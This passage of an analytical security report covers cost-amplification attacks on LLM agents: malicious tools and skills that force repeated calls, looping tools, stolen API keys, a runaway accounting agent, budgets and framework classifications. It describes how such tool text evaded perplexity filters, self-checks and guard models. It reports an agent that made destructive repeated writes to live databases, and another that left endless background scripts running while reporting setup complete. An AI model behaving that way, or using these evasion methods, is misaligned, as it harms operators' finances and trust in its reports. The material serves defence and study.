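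Zhang and colleagues classify OverThink as a resource consumption attack, distinct from attempts to obtain harmful output or private information. This doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues sort attacks by their effect on generation, not by how the attacker gets in. Gu and colleagues explicitly separate the effect from the attacker's route, treating retrieved content as one of several channels through which an attacker can trigger the same expensive computation.

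Under the definition used here, indirect prompt injection includes planted text that tells the model to solve a problem, but not a picture that is merely laborious to interpret. Both are resource amplification through third-party content. Versions that present a decoy as part of the subject are borderline cases, because the text may only state that an answer depends on a calculation. Whether that counts as an instruction depends on the wording, and reasonable people could disagree about a particular sentence.

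The distinction affects which defence is likely to work. A model that ignored every instruction in a web page could still waste tokens on a page that contained none. The page wouldn't have to come from an attacker. A recipe website might include a Sudoku for its readers, and a model that stopped to solve it would waste tokens in the same way. Limiting the model's reasoning according to the user's question would help whether or not an attacker wrote the page, but a search for hidden instructions would find nothing on the recipe page.

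## Malicious tools that multiply an agent's calls

Unlike a poisoned web page, a malicious tool can keep reacting to what the model does, because it replies to every call and can use each reply to request another. The output cap limits how much reasoning a decoy like OverThink's can cause in one response, but each new call leads to another response with its own cap.

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool server describes in ordinary text what each tool does and what input it needs. The model reads the descriptions, chooses a tool, sends a request and reads the reply. The operator may have written the server or connected the agent to one that a stranger runs.

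### A tool that withholds its result

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied an attacker who controls only one such server and can't see inside the model or change the user's question. The attack begins only when the agent has a legitimate reason to use the tool. The server keeps the tool's name, function and final result, and changes only the text that the model reads. This text makes the model treat the procedure as unfinished and call the tool again, with a great deal of filler in every call. After several rounds, the server returns the real result and the agent answers the user.

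The researchers tested six models on their own hardware, in a simulator built from an existing agent program, Qwen-Agent. The tasks came from two public collections, ToolBench and BFCL, and each normally needed a single tool. For the baseline, they ran the same 464 requests with unaltered servers. These are some of the results:

| Model and tasks | Normal output tokens | Output tokens under attack | Increase | Tasks completed normally | Attack worked and task completed |
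|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658× | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B, ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| Seed 32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The paper describes the 658-fold increase as a rise in cost per query, but the figure counts only output tokens. It is also high in large part because the baseline was only 87 tokens. Seed produced nearly 28,000 more tokens than Mistral Large, yet its factor is a tenth of Mistral Large's. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, the attack would cost $2.29 per request in the first row and $3.40 in the last.

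These calls were unusually long. Zhou and colleagues allowed a rival attack six calls to match their own, which suggests that a typical call in their attack used between 9,500 and 15,000 tokens. Each call still fitted under the cap of 16,384 tokens per response.

An automated search refined the server's wording by trying small edits and building on the ones that worked. The wording needed little refinement for Llama, since a hand-written version had already produced 87% as many tokens as the refined one. With Qwen, the search raised the average token count from 37,425 to 65,273 and the success rate from 51.3% to 80.5%.

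The extra work also raised total energy use by a factor of 100 to 560. For Llama on the ToolBench tasks, it rose from 5.6 watt-hours to 3,159. The working data for unfinished answers normally took up less than 1% of the memory set aside for it, but under attack it peaked at 35% to 74%. Other work on the same processors ran at about half its usual speed, even though the memory never filled up. The simulator handled 25 requests at a time, and a service where only a few requests used the malicious tool would presumably slow down less.

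### What the monitors missed

A perplexity filter could not catch this attack. Zhou and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score of any ordinary tool description, which was between 39 and 94 depending on the scoring model. The attack's text scored between 11 and 15, so it was more predictable than some ordinary descriptions.

They also asked the models to watch their own behaviour and stop if it looked suspicious, and had two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, judge the full record of each task. Each of the three methods flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The safety models look for unsafe content, which these attacks did not contain. The failure of the self-check is more worrying, because the models could have noticed the pointless filler but apparently accepted it as part of the procedure.

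Limits on tokens and tool calls per session restricted the cost. The paper considers them inadequate because the attack adapted to the limits and used most of the allowance while the task still succeeded. That criticism is fair if the limits are meant to detect attacks, but they might satisfy an operator who mainly wants to avoid a ruinous bill.

### Why a cap on each response doesn't limit the total

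If an agent makes 60 calls and writes 1,500 tokens in each, it writes 90,000 tokens in total without ever reaching a cap of 2,000 tokens per response. Most of the bill comes from input, however, because the model usually has to reread the whole history before every step.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each call adds *T* tokens to the history, then over *N* calls:

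total input = *N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

With a first prompt of 2,000 tokens, 1,500 more after each call, and the prices of GPT-6.2 Astra, the bill grows like this:

| Calls | Output tokens | Input tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2,000 | $0.08 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 87,500 | $1.30 |
| 30 | 45,000 | 712,500 | $7.50 |
| 60 | 90,000 | 2,775,000 | $25.80 |

Going from 30 calls to 60 more than triples the cost. The example assumes short tool replies and leaves out the discount for input the provider has recently stored. With a 90% discount, the 60 calls would cost about $6.50, still about 85 times the price of the first call.

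A tool can also add to the history by sending long replies. In *Persistent Billable State*, the malicious tool padded its results and encouraged further calls, so the victim paid to process the same padding repeatedly. Across 243 test runs, some without an attack, the total input in one session reached 14,293 times the input of its first call. Among the sessions whose price could be calculated, the most expensive attack cost $3.40 and the most expensive normal session cost 2.5 cents.

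### Loops made of ordinary steps

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, built tools whose requests look reasonable individually. One tool might prompt the agent to validate a result, the next might prompt it to refine that result, and a later one might send it back to the beginning. They added 14 such tools to the 44 normal ones available to Qwen Code, a coding agent that developers use for real work.

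Average token use rose between 5.5 and 142.4 times, depending on the model. MiniMax-M2 had the largest increase, from 45,900 tokens per problem to 6.5 million, and its time per problem rose from 82 seconds to 38 minutes. Even if all 6.5 million were input tokens, they would cost $52 at GPT-6.2 Astra's undiscounted price. The averages cover only seven programming problems, and a few runaway cases raised them a lot. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 971 times its normal number of tokens. Some runs never finished and had to be cut off.

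The loops sometimes made the agent fail the user's task. In separate tests with a simpler agent, most models' accuracy on difficult science questions barely changed, but three models' accuracy fell below 10% on a set of programming tasks. The loops either used up the time the agent needed for the task or led it to "refine" a correct program until it no longer worked.

Lee and colleagues also tried NoWait, a method that shortens reasoning by suppressing words that models tend to use when they start to recheck their reasoning. Token use still rose as much as 15-fold. NoWait can shorten each step, but it can't control the number of steps.

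### A malicious skill in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can run programs and manage files on its owner's computer. Users can install skills, the reusable instructions described earlier, from a public registry called ClawHub. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the withheld-result attack into an OpenClaw skill and measured it with commercial models and real billing.

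| Model | Normal request | Mildest version | Strongest version | Input tokens, strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.02 | $0.08 | $0.29 | 16.4× |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.02 | 2.9× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.19 | $0.80 | $1.01 | 5.1× |

These costs are upper limits because they don't include the discounts for stored input that most of the input qualified for. Claude didn't return the expected result under the strongest version, so the user would have paid a dollar without getting it.

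The increases are much smaller than those in *Beyond Max Tokens*, partly because the models wrote short scripts to generate the filler. A simulator with one tool per task probably doesn't allow this. Gemini never wrote more than 1,273 tokens, and nearly all the extra cost came from rereading its growing history. The ratios also have different baselines. A normal OpenClaw request already took between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, because each call includes the assistant's instructions and the text of every enabled skill, so a 658-fold increase would be hard to reach.

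### When agents keep each other busy

Messages between agents can have the same effect as a tool's replies. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than the owner asked two agents to relay each other's messages, and the conversation went on for at least nine days. The researchers later found that a user had been stepping in every few messages to make the agents continue, though *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, cites this as a case of two agents trapped in a loop. The exchange took about 60,000 tokens, roughly what one request used in *Beyond Max Tokens*, and would cost at most $2.40 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices.

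*CORBA* (2025) describes a more deliberate attack, in which a message keeps an agent busy with useless repetition and makes it pass the message on. In principle, this blocks every agent the message can reach. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that a warning against self-spreading instructions gave agents fairly general protection, and that stronger Claude models tended to resist such messages without it. The paper could not rule out a more sophisticated message that evades the warning. The warning also may not help when two agents simply keep replying to each other, because neither agent's messages have to contain an instruction to spread.

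### Injection, supply chain or too much freedom?

A malicious tool's messages fit the definition of indirect prompt injection, because they are instructions from a third party that no user authorised to order tens of thousands of tokens of filler. That classification suggests separating instructions from data as a defence, but this is as hard here as with skill files, because a model can't use a tool while ignoring its instructions. A booking system may need a date in a particular format, and many genuine services require several verification steps before they release anything. Dong, Lu and colleagues used this kind of excuse, and they argue that a compliant agent can't recognise an illegitimate procedure from its structure.

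Calling the attack a supply-chain compromise draws attention to the decision to connect the server or install the skill. Vetting at that point could include checking the publisher, reading the descriptions and comparing the cost of a few test tasks with and without the tool. It would also protect against more serious harms than a large bill. Lee and colleagues note that malicious MCP packages have already appeared on npm, a public software library, and that one demonstration used a poisoned tool to extract private WhatsApp messages. But approval of a remote server can quickly become outdated, because its owner can change the messages without the operator installing anything. A skill stored on the operator's own machine is easier to keep at the approved version.

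Vetting also works only if the problem is in the tool. In *Sponge Tool Attack*, the attacker rewrites the prompt to make tool use less efficient and leaves the tools unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack.

A third consideration is the agent's freedom to act. If a person had to approve a third call to the same tool, the attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* could have ended after two of its roughly six calls. Removing the tool would be less useful, since the user's task required it. More freedom even helped in OpenClaw, where the models were allowed to run scripts and so didn't have to write the filler themselves. But running scripts has its own risks. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Such scripts can occupy a computer indefinitely without using any tokens, so a token budget would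 not detect them.

None of these labels describes what the victim lost. The attacks above mainly cost the victim money, which makes them denial of wallet. On shared hardware they also slow service for other users, which could amount to denial of service. An attacker may benefit too. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes LeechHijack, in which a tool slips the attacker's own computing jobs into the agent's work and the victim pays for them.

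### A budget for the whole task

A task budget covers every call in one job, including input, reasoning, retries and the calls of any other agents that the first one brings in. If each agent had its own budget, a loop among ten agents could use ten times as much. The software that enforces the limit must run outside the agent, so that a tool's messages can't override it.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make such a limit firm. Before each call, the software counts the input tokens, adds the longest answer the model is allowed to give, and sends the request only if the remaining budget covers both. After the call, it deducts what was actually used. This method needs a cap on each response, because without one the software can't calculate the most the next call could cost. With a budget of $2 and a cap of 2,000 tokens, the 60-call chain in the earlier example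 would stop after 13 calls.

The limit can also stop legitimate work. Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran 24 legitimate multi-step tasks on Mistral Small 4 with a fixed budget of 10 cents each, and the agent completed only 13. When they released up to 6 cents more as the agent reached milestones, it completed 22, and the average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. The software checked the milestones itself and ignored claims of progress from the model or the tool. This matters because the server in *Beyond Max Tokens* keeps an agent going by sending false progress reports.

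*Bounded Autonomy* goes further and divides a task into steps, each with an allowance that the agent can't renew by retrying. Its baseline is an agent that follows the same plan without limits. On normal tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, both used about 180,000 tokens and completed 76%. When a tool returned half a megabyte of repetitive text, the limits cut average use from 913,000 tokens to about a quarter of that, and the success rate fell by only three percentage points. When the tool kept returning errors, the limits saved just 5%, because the unrestricted agent didn't waste many tokens on errors either. Under the heaviest attack with repeated padding, the limits saved 22.5%, but the agent completed 43% of its tasks instead of 57%.

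Chen, Lyu and colleagues set aside part of the budget for restarting a step that is interrupted when the money runs out. The step restarts from the last point that the software had verified. Under attack, the agent completed between 55% and 64% of its tasks with this reserve, compared with between 21% and 31% without it. The whole task shares one finite reserve, so an attacker can't get more money by causing more interruptions.

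Both systems rely on progress that software can check. An airline can look in its booking database to see whether the agent has changed a ticket. A half-finished literature review has no equivalent record, so the operator has to set a spending limit in advance, and a thorough search may reach it before a malicious tool has done anything.

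## Large bills without a hostile prompt: stolen keys, runaway agents and heavy users

A task budget limits spending whether or not anyone is attacking. A large bill doesn't prove that there was an attack, and losses can occur without a hostile prompt. A company may owe $50,000 because a thief used its account or because its own software got stuck, and a provider may lose money on a subscriber who simply uses the model a lot.

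Attacks, faults and heavy use differ in authority and intention. In an attack, someone deliberately imposes costs they have no right to impose. In a fault, a system that its owner started does something nobody wanted. In heavy use, a legitimate customer gets the work they wanted, but it costs more than the provider planned for.

### How thieves get access and sell it

Software that uses a model through a provider's interface sends an API key, a string of characters the provider uses to identify which account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can spend the account holder's money. The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted models through compromised credentials or exposed connections. The name is modelled on cryptojacking, the secret mining of cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

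In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* estimated that a thief using an expensive model could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's security business. In some of these, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access, according to Muncaster (2026) in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that they were in North America, South America and Asia Pacific.

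The thieves usually start with a model key or a credential for the victim's wider cloud account, either stolen or left exposed. Some exploit flaws in the software that companies use to route requests between models. Keys can also leak through another company's product. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a group called TeamPCP that stole AI service credentials in a series of software supply chain attacks. A cloud credential can be worse to lose than a model key, because a thief may be able to use it to switch on models that the victim never enabled. Sysdig saw thieves try this.

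Much of the stolen access is for sale. Google has noticed that some criminals break in while others, called LLM Mixers, combine access from several sources and resell it through a single gateway. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a similar campaign whose organisers searched for exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Researchers' decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

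Techzine reported that resellers in that campaign charged 40% to 60% below the retail price. At those prices, $100,000 of usage billed to a victim could bring in $40,000 to $60,000. This resale income gives LLMjackers a motive that OverThink attackers lack.

Some of those buyers may not know they are using stolen access. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited access for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. Its customers may think it is an ordinary subscription that happens to be very cheap.

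### Millions of ordinary requests

People who buy cheap stolen access mostly want what other users want. When Sysdig examined requests made with stolen access in 2024, most were for role-playing conversations, according to the news site CyberInsider. Sysdig also found that some people used stolen access themselves, while others sold it to customers whom a provider had banned or who lived in sanctioned countries. Some of these users will ask for forbidden content, but access can be stolen and used without such requests.

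The requests don't have to be long either. At the prices used earlier, a two-sentence question with a 500-token answer costs about 2 cents. A thief who sent only these would need 4.9 million requests to spend $100,000, or 57 a second for a whole day. Each request would have an amplification factor of 1, so that measure can't detect an attack that relies on the number of requests.

A small Polish company that runs a taxi dispatch service gives an example in *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum. On 10 July 2026, its account made 1,041,183 requests in 90 minutes, starting just after 3 a.m. Polish time. They cost $13,946, or about 1.3 cents each. About a third failed, apparently because they exceeded Google's rate limits. If the failed requests were free, the others cost about 2 cents each.

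The company calls the charges unauthorised. It says that Google's trust and safety staff flagged the project, but that a billing review found "no evidence of abuse". This is only the company's side of the dispute. Request counts can't show whether the charges were unauthorised, because a bug in the company's own software could also send a million requests. Evidence about where the requests came from would be more useful. The company has a large sum at stake, because a customer has a much better case for a refund after a theft than after a programming mistake.

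Other cases are similar. In *Urgent*, another thread on the forum, a reply describes a project that normally cost $3 a month and ran up $4,897 in one day, through 1.65 million requests on a single key at about a third of a cent each. Shivam (2026), reporting on a study by the security company CrowdStrike, mentions nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

A large company is harder to protect in this way because its normal traffic is heavy. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, warns that intruders can use a company's AI services to run further attacks at the company's expense, hiding their traffic among its expected requests. It recommends revoking credentials and ending active sessions at the same time. Otherwise, an intruder who loses a key might continue through an open session.

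Resold access can also make attacks on other organisations cheaper. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A stolen key may therefore also help someone attack an organisation the account holder has never heard of, and that organisation's losses will not appear on any AI bill.

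### The accounting agent

No thief was involved in the best-documented runaway agent of 2026. Mandiant described the case in its September report, and Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, made it the headline of a news story. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells it in more detail:

1. A global financial company gave an agent the job of resolving discrepancies in its accounts, with permission to read and change its internal billing databases.
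2. The agent reached a record with a corrupted null, a marker that normally means a value is missing.
3. It called a formatting tool to deal with the record, and the tool failed.
4. The agent neither stopped nor asked for help. It kept trying to correct the record, and every attempt involved more paid calls.
5. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

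That comes to about $3.30 per call, roughly 250 times the taxi company's average. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, $3.30 would buy about 83,000 output tokens or more than 400,000 input tokens. The agent made at least four calls a second, and no model could write 83,000 tokens in a quarter of a second, so either many calls ran at the same time, or most of the money went on rereading a long history or on other cloud services.

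An alarm on the number of requests would have suited the taxi company, which had an extraordinary number of cheap ones, but it might have missed this case. Four requests a second may be normal for a global financial company, and 15,000 is a small number beside a million. An alarm on cost per call would have worked better here.

A cap on each response wouldn't have stopped the agent, for the same reason that it doesn't stop a malicious tool. Churchill argues that the company needed limits on total spending and on the rate of calls, checked before each paid call. With a spending limit of $500, the agent would have stopped after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds at its average pace. An email warning probably wouldn't have saved much, because somebody would still have had to read it and find the right process to stop.

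Churchill adds that the agent should have stopped at an error it couldn't resolve and passed the record to a person. This addresses the fault more directly than a budget does. A temporary network failure may justify two or three retries, but retrying won't repair a corrupted record.

The rest of the damage happened because the agent could write directly to the live databases. If it could only have proposed corrections for a person or a separate program to approve, the loop would have wasted money without touching those databases. A spending limit alone couldn't guarantee their safety, because even the first attempt might write something harmful while costing too little to reach the limit.

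Programmers routinely test accounting software with missing and malformed values, and such a test might well have exposed the loop before the agent worked on real accounts. Churchill also says that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem, since nobody was attacking, but that is true only of tests limited to malicious input.

The agent could have behaved in exactly the same way if an outsider had corrupted the record on purpose. That would have been an attack, but not a prompt injection, because a broken value contains no instruction. The company couldn't tell the two cases apart from a log of the agent's calls, so it would have to find out who or what had last changed the record.

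### Subscribers who use too much

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on its flat $200-a-month Pro plan because people used it much more than expected. He was describing a pricing mistake, not abuse by customers.

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on its Claude subscriptions, to start at the end of August. It expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said some customers ran its coding agent, Claude Code, around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200-a-month plan. Even $20,000 of use would be 100 times the monthly fee, although the provider would lose less than the difference because list prices are higher than the cost of running the model.

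Anthropic estimated that subscribers to its $20 plan could use Claude Code with the Sonnet 4 model for 40 to 80 hours a week, and those on the $200 plan for 240 to 480 hours. A week has 168 hours, so a customer on the $200 plan could use that many only by running several sessions at once. A programmer might have good reason to do this, such as having one agent fix a bug while another writes tests and a third updates the documentation.

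Users still objected. Earlier that month, some had complained that Claude Code's limits had become tighter without notice, which made it hard to plan their work. Anthropic sold the $200 plan as offering 20 times the usage of the $20 plan, but the estimates gave it only six times as many hours with Sonnet 4, plus some hours with a larger model. Customers who choose an expensive plan for its high limits have a fair complaint if those limits change after they have paid.

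In June 2025, the coding tool Cursor replaced the monthly allowance of 500 requests on its $20 plan with an allowance measured in dollars of model use. The company explained that the hardest requests now cost about ten times as much as simple ones. Counting requests had worked only while their costs were similar. Some customers misunderstood the new plan and were charged unexpectedly, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds.

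Heavy use can also hide a breach of the rules. Anthropic also cited account sharing and resale as reasons for its limits. Mandiant describes criminals who pool premium accounts behind one gateway to share costs and get around billing limits. This arrangement involves no stolen keys, and somebody may have paid for every account, but the provider serves many people for one person's fee. From usage totals alone, a pooled account looks much like a busy programmer's. Mandiant suggests that providers look for the network infrastructure that such gateways use.

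A weekly quota limits the loss from both the programmer and the pool without the provider having to accuse either. This helps when most customers who reach the limit are honest.

### Telling the cases apart

| | Stolen access | Runaway agent | Heavy subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acted** | A thief, or somebody who bought access from one | The company's own agent | A paying customer |
| **Authorised?** | No | To do the job, but not to spend $50,000 on one record | Yes, within the plan's terms |
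| **Who paid** | The account holder, unless the provider waives the charges | The company running the agent | The provider |
| **What logs could show** | Unfamiliar locations, hours or models | The same failed step, repeated under the usual credentials | Varied work over many hours |
| **Response** | Revoke the key and look for a wider break-in | Stop the loop and repair what caused it | Change the price or the quota |

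The entries for logs are only clues. A company's developers may start using a new model from a new office, and a thief may work slowly during business hours. An operator who can't tell a theft from a fault can sensibly revoke the key first, since that should stop either one. If the company then gives its software a new key and the heavy use resumes at once, the cause is probably inside the company, though a thief who still has access to its systems could also have copied the new key.

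Revoking access is a poor way to deal with a heavy subscriber, because it cuts off a customer who has kept to the agreement and doesn't stop the next one from using the plan just as heavily.

If a company treated all of these events as prompt attacks, its investigators would start by reading prompts, which may show nothing wrong. If a stolen key is running up charges of $100,000 a day, each hour of delay in disabling it costs about $4,200. The investigators might also miss a larger intrusion. Google found that these thieves, once inside, try to widen their permissions and search for more credentials, so an unexpected AI bill may be the first sign that someone has broken into the company's cloud account.

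The same mistake would distort a company's statistics. A recorded rise in prompt attacks might reflect careless handling of keys or an underpriced subscription plan, and the company could spend money on a better prompt filter without reducing its losses.

### One budget for every cause

A hard spending limit takes effect whatever is causing the charges. The table shows how soon a daily limit of $1,000 would have stopped the spending in four of these cases, assuming charges built up at a steady rate.

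| Case | Total charge | Time to reach $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | $50,000 in under an hour | At most 72 seconds |
| Taxi company | $13,946 in 90 minutes | 6 minutes |
| A victim losing $100,000 a day | $100,000 in 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| The $3-a-month project | $4,897 in about 6 hours | 75 minutes |

A $1,000 limit is far too high for a project that normally costs $3 a month. A $10 limit would have cut off the owner's access after about 45 seconds, while still allowing more than three months' normal spending in a single day.

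A hard spending limit would cap the taxi company's bill but could interrupt its service. If a thief used up the day's allowance at three in the morning, any part of the dispatch system that relied on the model would be unavailable when people needed taxis to get to work. Separate keys and budgets for each application would reduce this risk, because a thief with a key stolen from a test project couldn't use up the dispatch budget.

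Thieves who hold many keys can stay below the limit on each one. With a hundred keys, each limited to $1,000 a day, they can spend $100,000 a day. If the keys belong to different companies, no victim can see the total. A provider that sees all the accounts has a better chance of noticing that the requests come through the same gateway.

An intruder who can enable new models in a cloud account may also be able to raise its spending limit, so the credential an application uses to call a model shouldn't have permission to change that limit.

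## How security frameworks classify these cases

Many companies label incidents like those above with names from a published security framework. The main frameworks often classify the same incident differently because they sort by different things. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, sorts incidents by the application weakness that allowed them. NIST sorts by what the attacker wanted to damage. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, catalogues what attackers do.

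### From denial of service to cost asymmetry

OWASP published its first Top 10 for language model applications in 2023, with separate entries for Model Denial of Service and Model Theft. In the 2025 edition, Unbounded Consumption replaced the entry on denial of service. Sauter's *Beyond DoS* links the change to the wider range of harms that excessive use can cause, including financial loss. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* illustrates the financial risk with a prompt that asks for a minimum number of tokens, similar to the request for 1,250 riddles.

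OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes an application that "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model to produce an answer). This can lead to denial of service, financial loss, slower service and model theft.

Model theft fits in that list because someone can imitate a model by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. An application without quotas allows this just as it allows a ruinous bill. The connection is easy to miss, since the imitator may pay for every token and other customers may notice nothing. The entry also includes side-channel attacks, in which an attacker exploits input filtering to learn about a model's weights or architecture. These fit less well, because nothing in OWASP's description of them requires heavy use.

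OWASP's 2025 entry recommends 15 defences, including input size limits, rate limits and timeouts, but no explicit cap on output tokens. A two-sentence request for riddles passes an input size check and counts as only one request towards a rate limit. OWASP also advises developers to stop any single request from using excessive resources, which covers the riddles, but developers must infer that this means limiting the length of the answer.

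OWASP (2026) released the next edition on 3 August 2026. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry now centres on cost asymmetry. Attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves" through crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows. OWASP no longer considers counting requests enough and recommends token-based cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt an agent when its use becomes abnormal.

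Cost asymmetry describes the shoe shop well, since a customer can spend the shop's money at almost no cost to themselves. It fits some other cases in the entry less well. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the definition still includes model cloning, where the attacker may pay full price. The runaway accounting agent had no attacker, but Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security, interviewed by ReversingLabs, counts agents stuck in loops as unbounded consumption because the budget runs out with or without an attacker.

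### A ranking based on votes and incidents

The 2026 edition was the first to combine OWASP's usual vote among practitioners with a record of actual incidents. This is how the order changed:

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 |
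| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (System Prompt Leakage in 2025) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 |

SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the same order for 2026. A table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* gives a different order, with Unbounded Consumption tenth, but the article's text says that this risk rose four places and that Improper Output Handling fell to tenth.

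The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 of them (86%) as detailed enough to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. ReversingLabs explains that the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh the practitioners' judgment.

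With these weights, a risk can rank highly even if it rarely appears in the incident record. If votes and incidents were each scored from 0 to 100, a risk with a vote score of 100 and an incident score of 0 would get 75 overall. A risk with a vote score of 70 would need an incident score above 90 to overtake it.

On incident data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten. OWASP kept it first and attributed the low incident count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP also points out that the risk exists wherever a model reads untrusted text, and agents read more of it than chatbots do.

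The explanation is plausible, but a low count could result from either working defences or rare attacks. The same argument would justify a high rank for any risk that people fear and spend money on. Labelling may also affect the count. EchoLeak began with an injected instruction and ended with a leak of private data, so a classifier that gave it a single label might have recorded only the leak.

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. Excessive Agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs, had similar rankings in both.

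Large bills are probably underrepresented in this kind of data too. Vulnerability databases record flaws in products, and a shop assistant that writes riddles on request may have no flaw that anyone would report. The taxi company described its million requests on a developer forum. Sixth place therefore doesn't show how often costly requests occur.

OWASP has no separate entry for jailbreaks. It defines prompt injection as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer didn't intend. This covers a user who gets a model to swear and, read literally, a customer who gets a shoe shop's AI assistant to tell riddles. This report's definition requires an instruction from someone without the authority to give it, so it covers fewer cases than OWASP's.

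### What the attacker wants

The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates an attacker's objective from the attacker's access. An attacker might control part of the training data, the model itself or the documents it reads, or might only be able to send it queries. EchoLeak and OverThink both depend on control of material that the model reads, but their objectives differ, so EchoLeak belongs under privacy and OverThink under availability.

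NIST and OWASP also classify model theft differently, for the same reason. NIST puts it under privacy because the attacker wants information about the model, whereas OWASP groups it with attacks that run up large bills because one missing quota allows both. A developer deciding what to build may find OWASP's grouping more useful, while an investigator who wants to know what a company lost will learn more from NIST's.

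A plain request that takes a lot of compute is hard to place in the NIST taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues index attacks on predictive AI, which classifies things or forecasts values, separately from attacks on generative AI, which produces text or images. "Energy-latency" attacks, which include sponge examples, appear only in the predictive index, even though their description mentions language processing. The generative index lists three attacks on availability: data poisoning, prompt injection and indirect prompt injection. The request for 1,250 riddles is not clearly any of these unless the operator's instructions forbid it.

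The text and the index also differ slightly. The index lists prompt injection under availability, but the section on attacks by a system's own user doesn't mention availability. Its examples of what the user might want are misuse, loss of privacy and loss of integrity. Gu and colleagues remark that availability was only "one small category" in the 2023 version of the taxonomy, and the 2025 version still has little on it for generative models.

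NIST defines availability by other users' access, so a bill falls outside the definition if the service keeps running smoothly. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude flaws that cause failures without an attacker, and leave conventional attacks on computer platforms to older taxonomies, which rules out the accounting agent and most thefts of API keys. These exclusions make sense in a taxonomy of attacks that exploit how machine learning works, but a company that used no other framework would have no category for some of its largest losses.

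NIST treats adversarial suffixes more clearly. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated search as one of several techniques for attacking a model through its prompt, along with hand-written role-play and using another model to write the attack. They note that many of these techniques work for more than one objective, which agrees with what Geiping and colleagues found when they gave the same search different targets.

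### What the attacker does

MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, has the closest match for a costly plain request. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* describes adversaries who deliberately push a victim's AI service beyond its normal operating capacity to increase its cost. The technique has three variants:

- MITRE's *Excessive Queries* covers large numbers of ordinary or simple requests, such as a million short questions.
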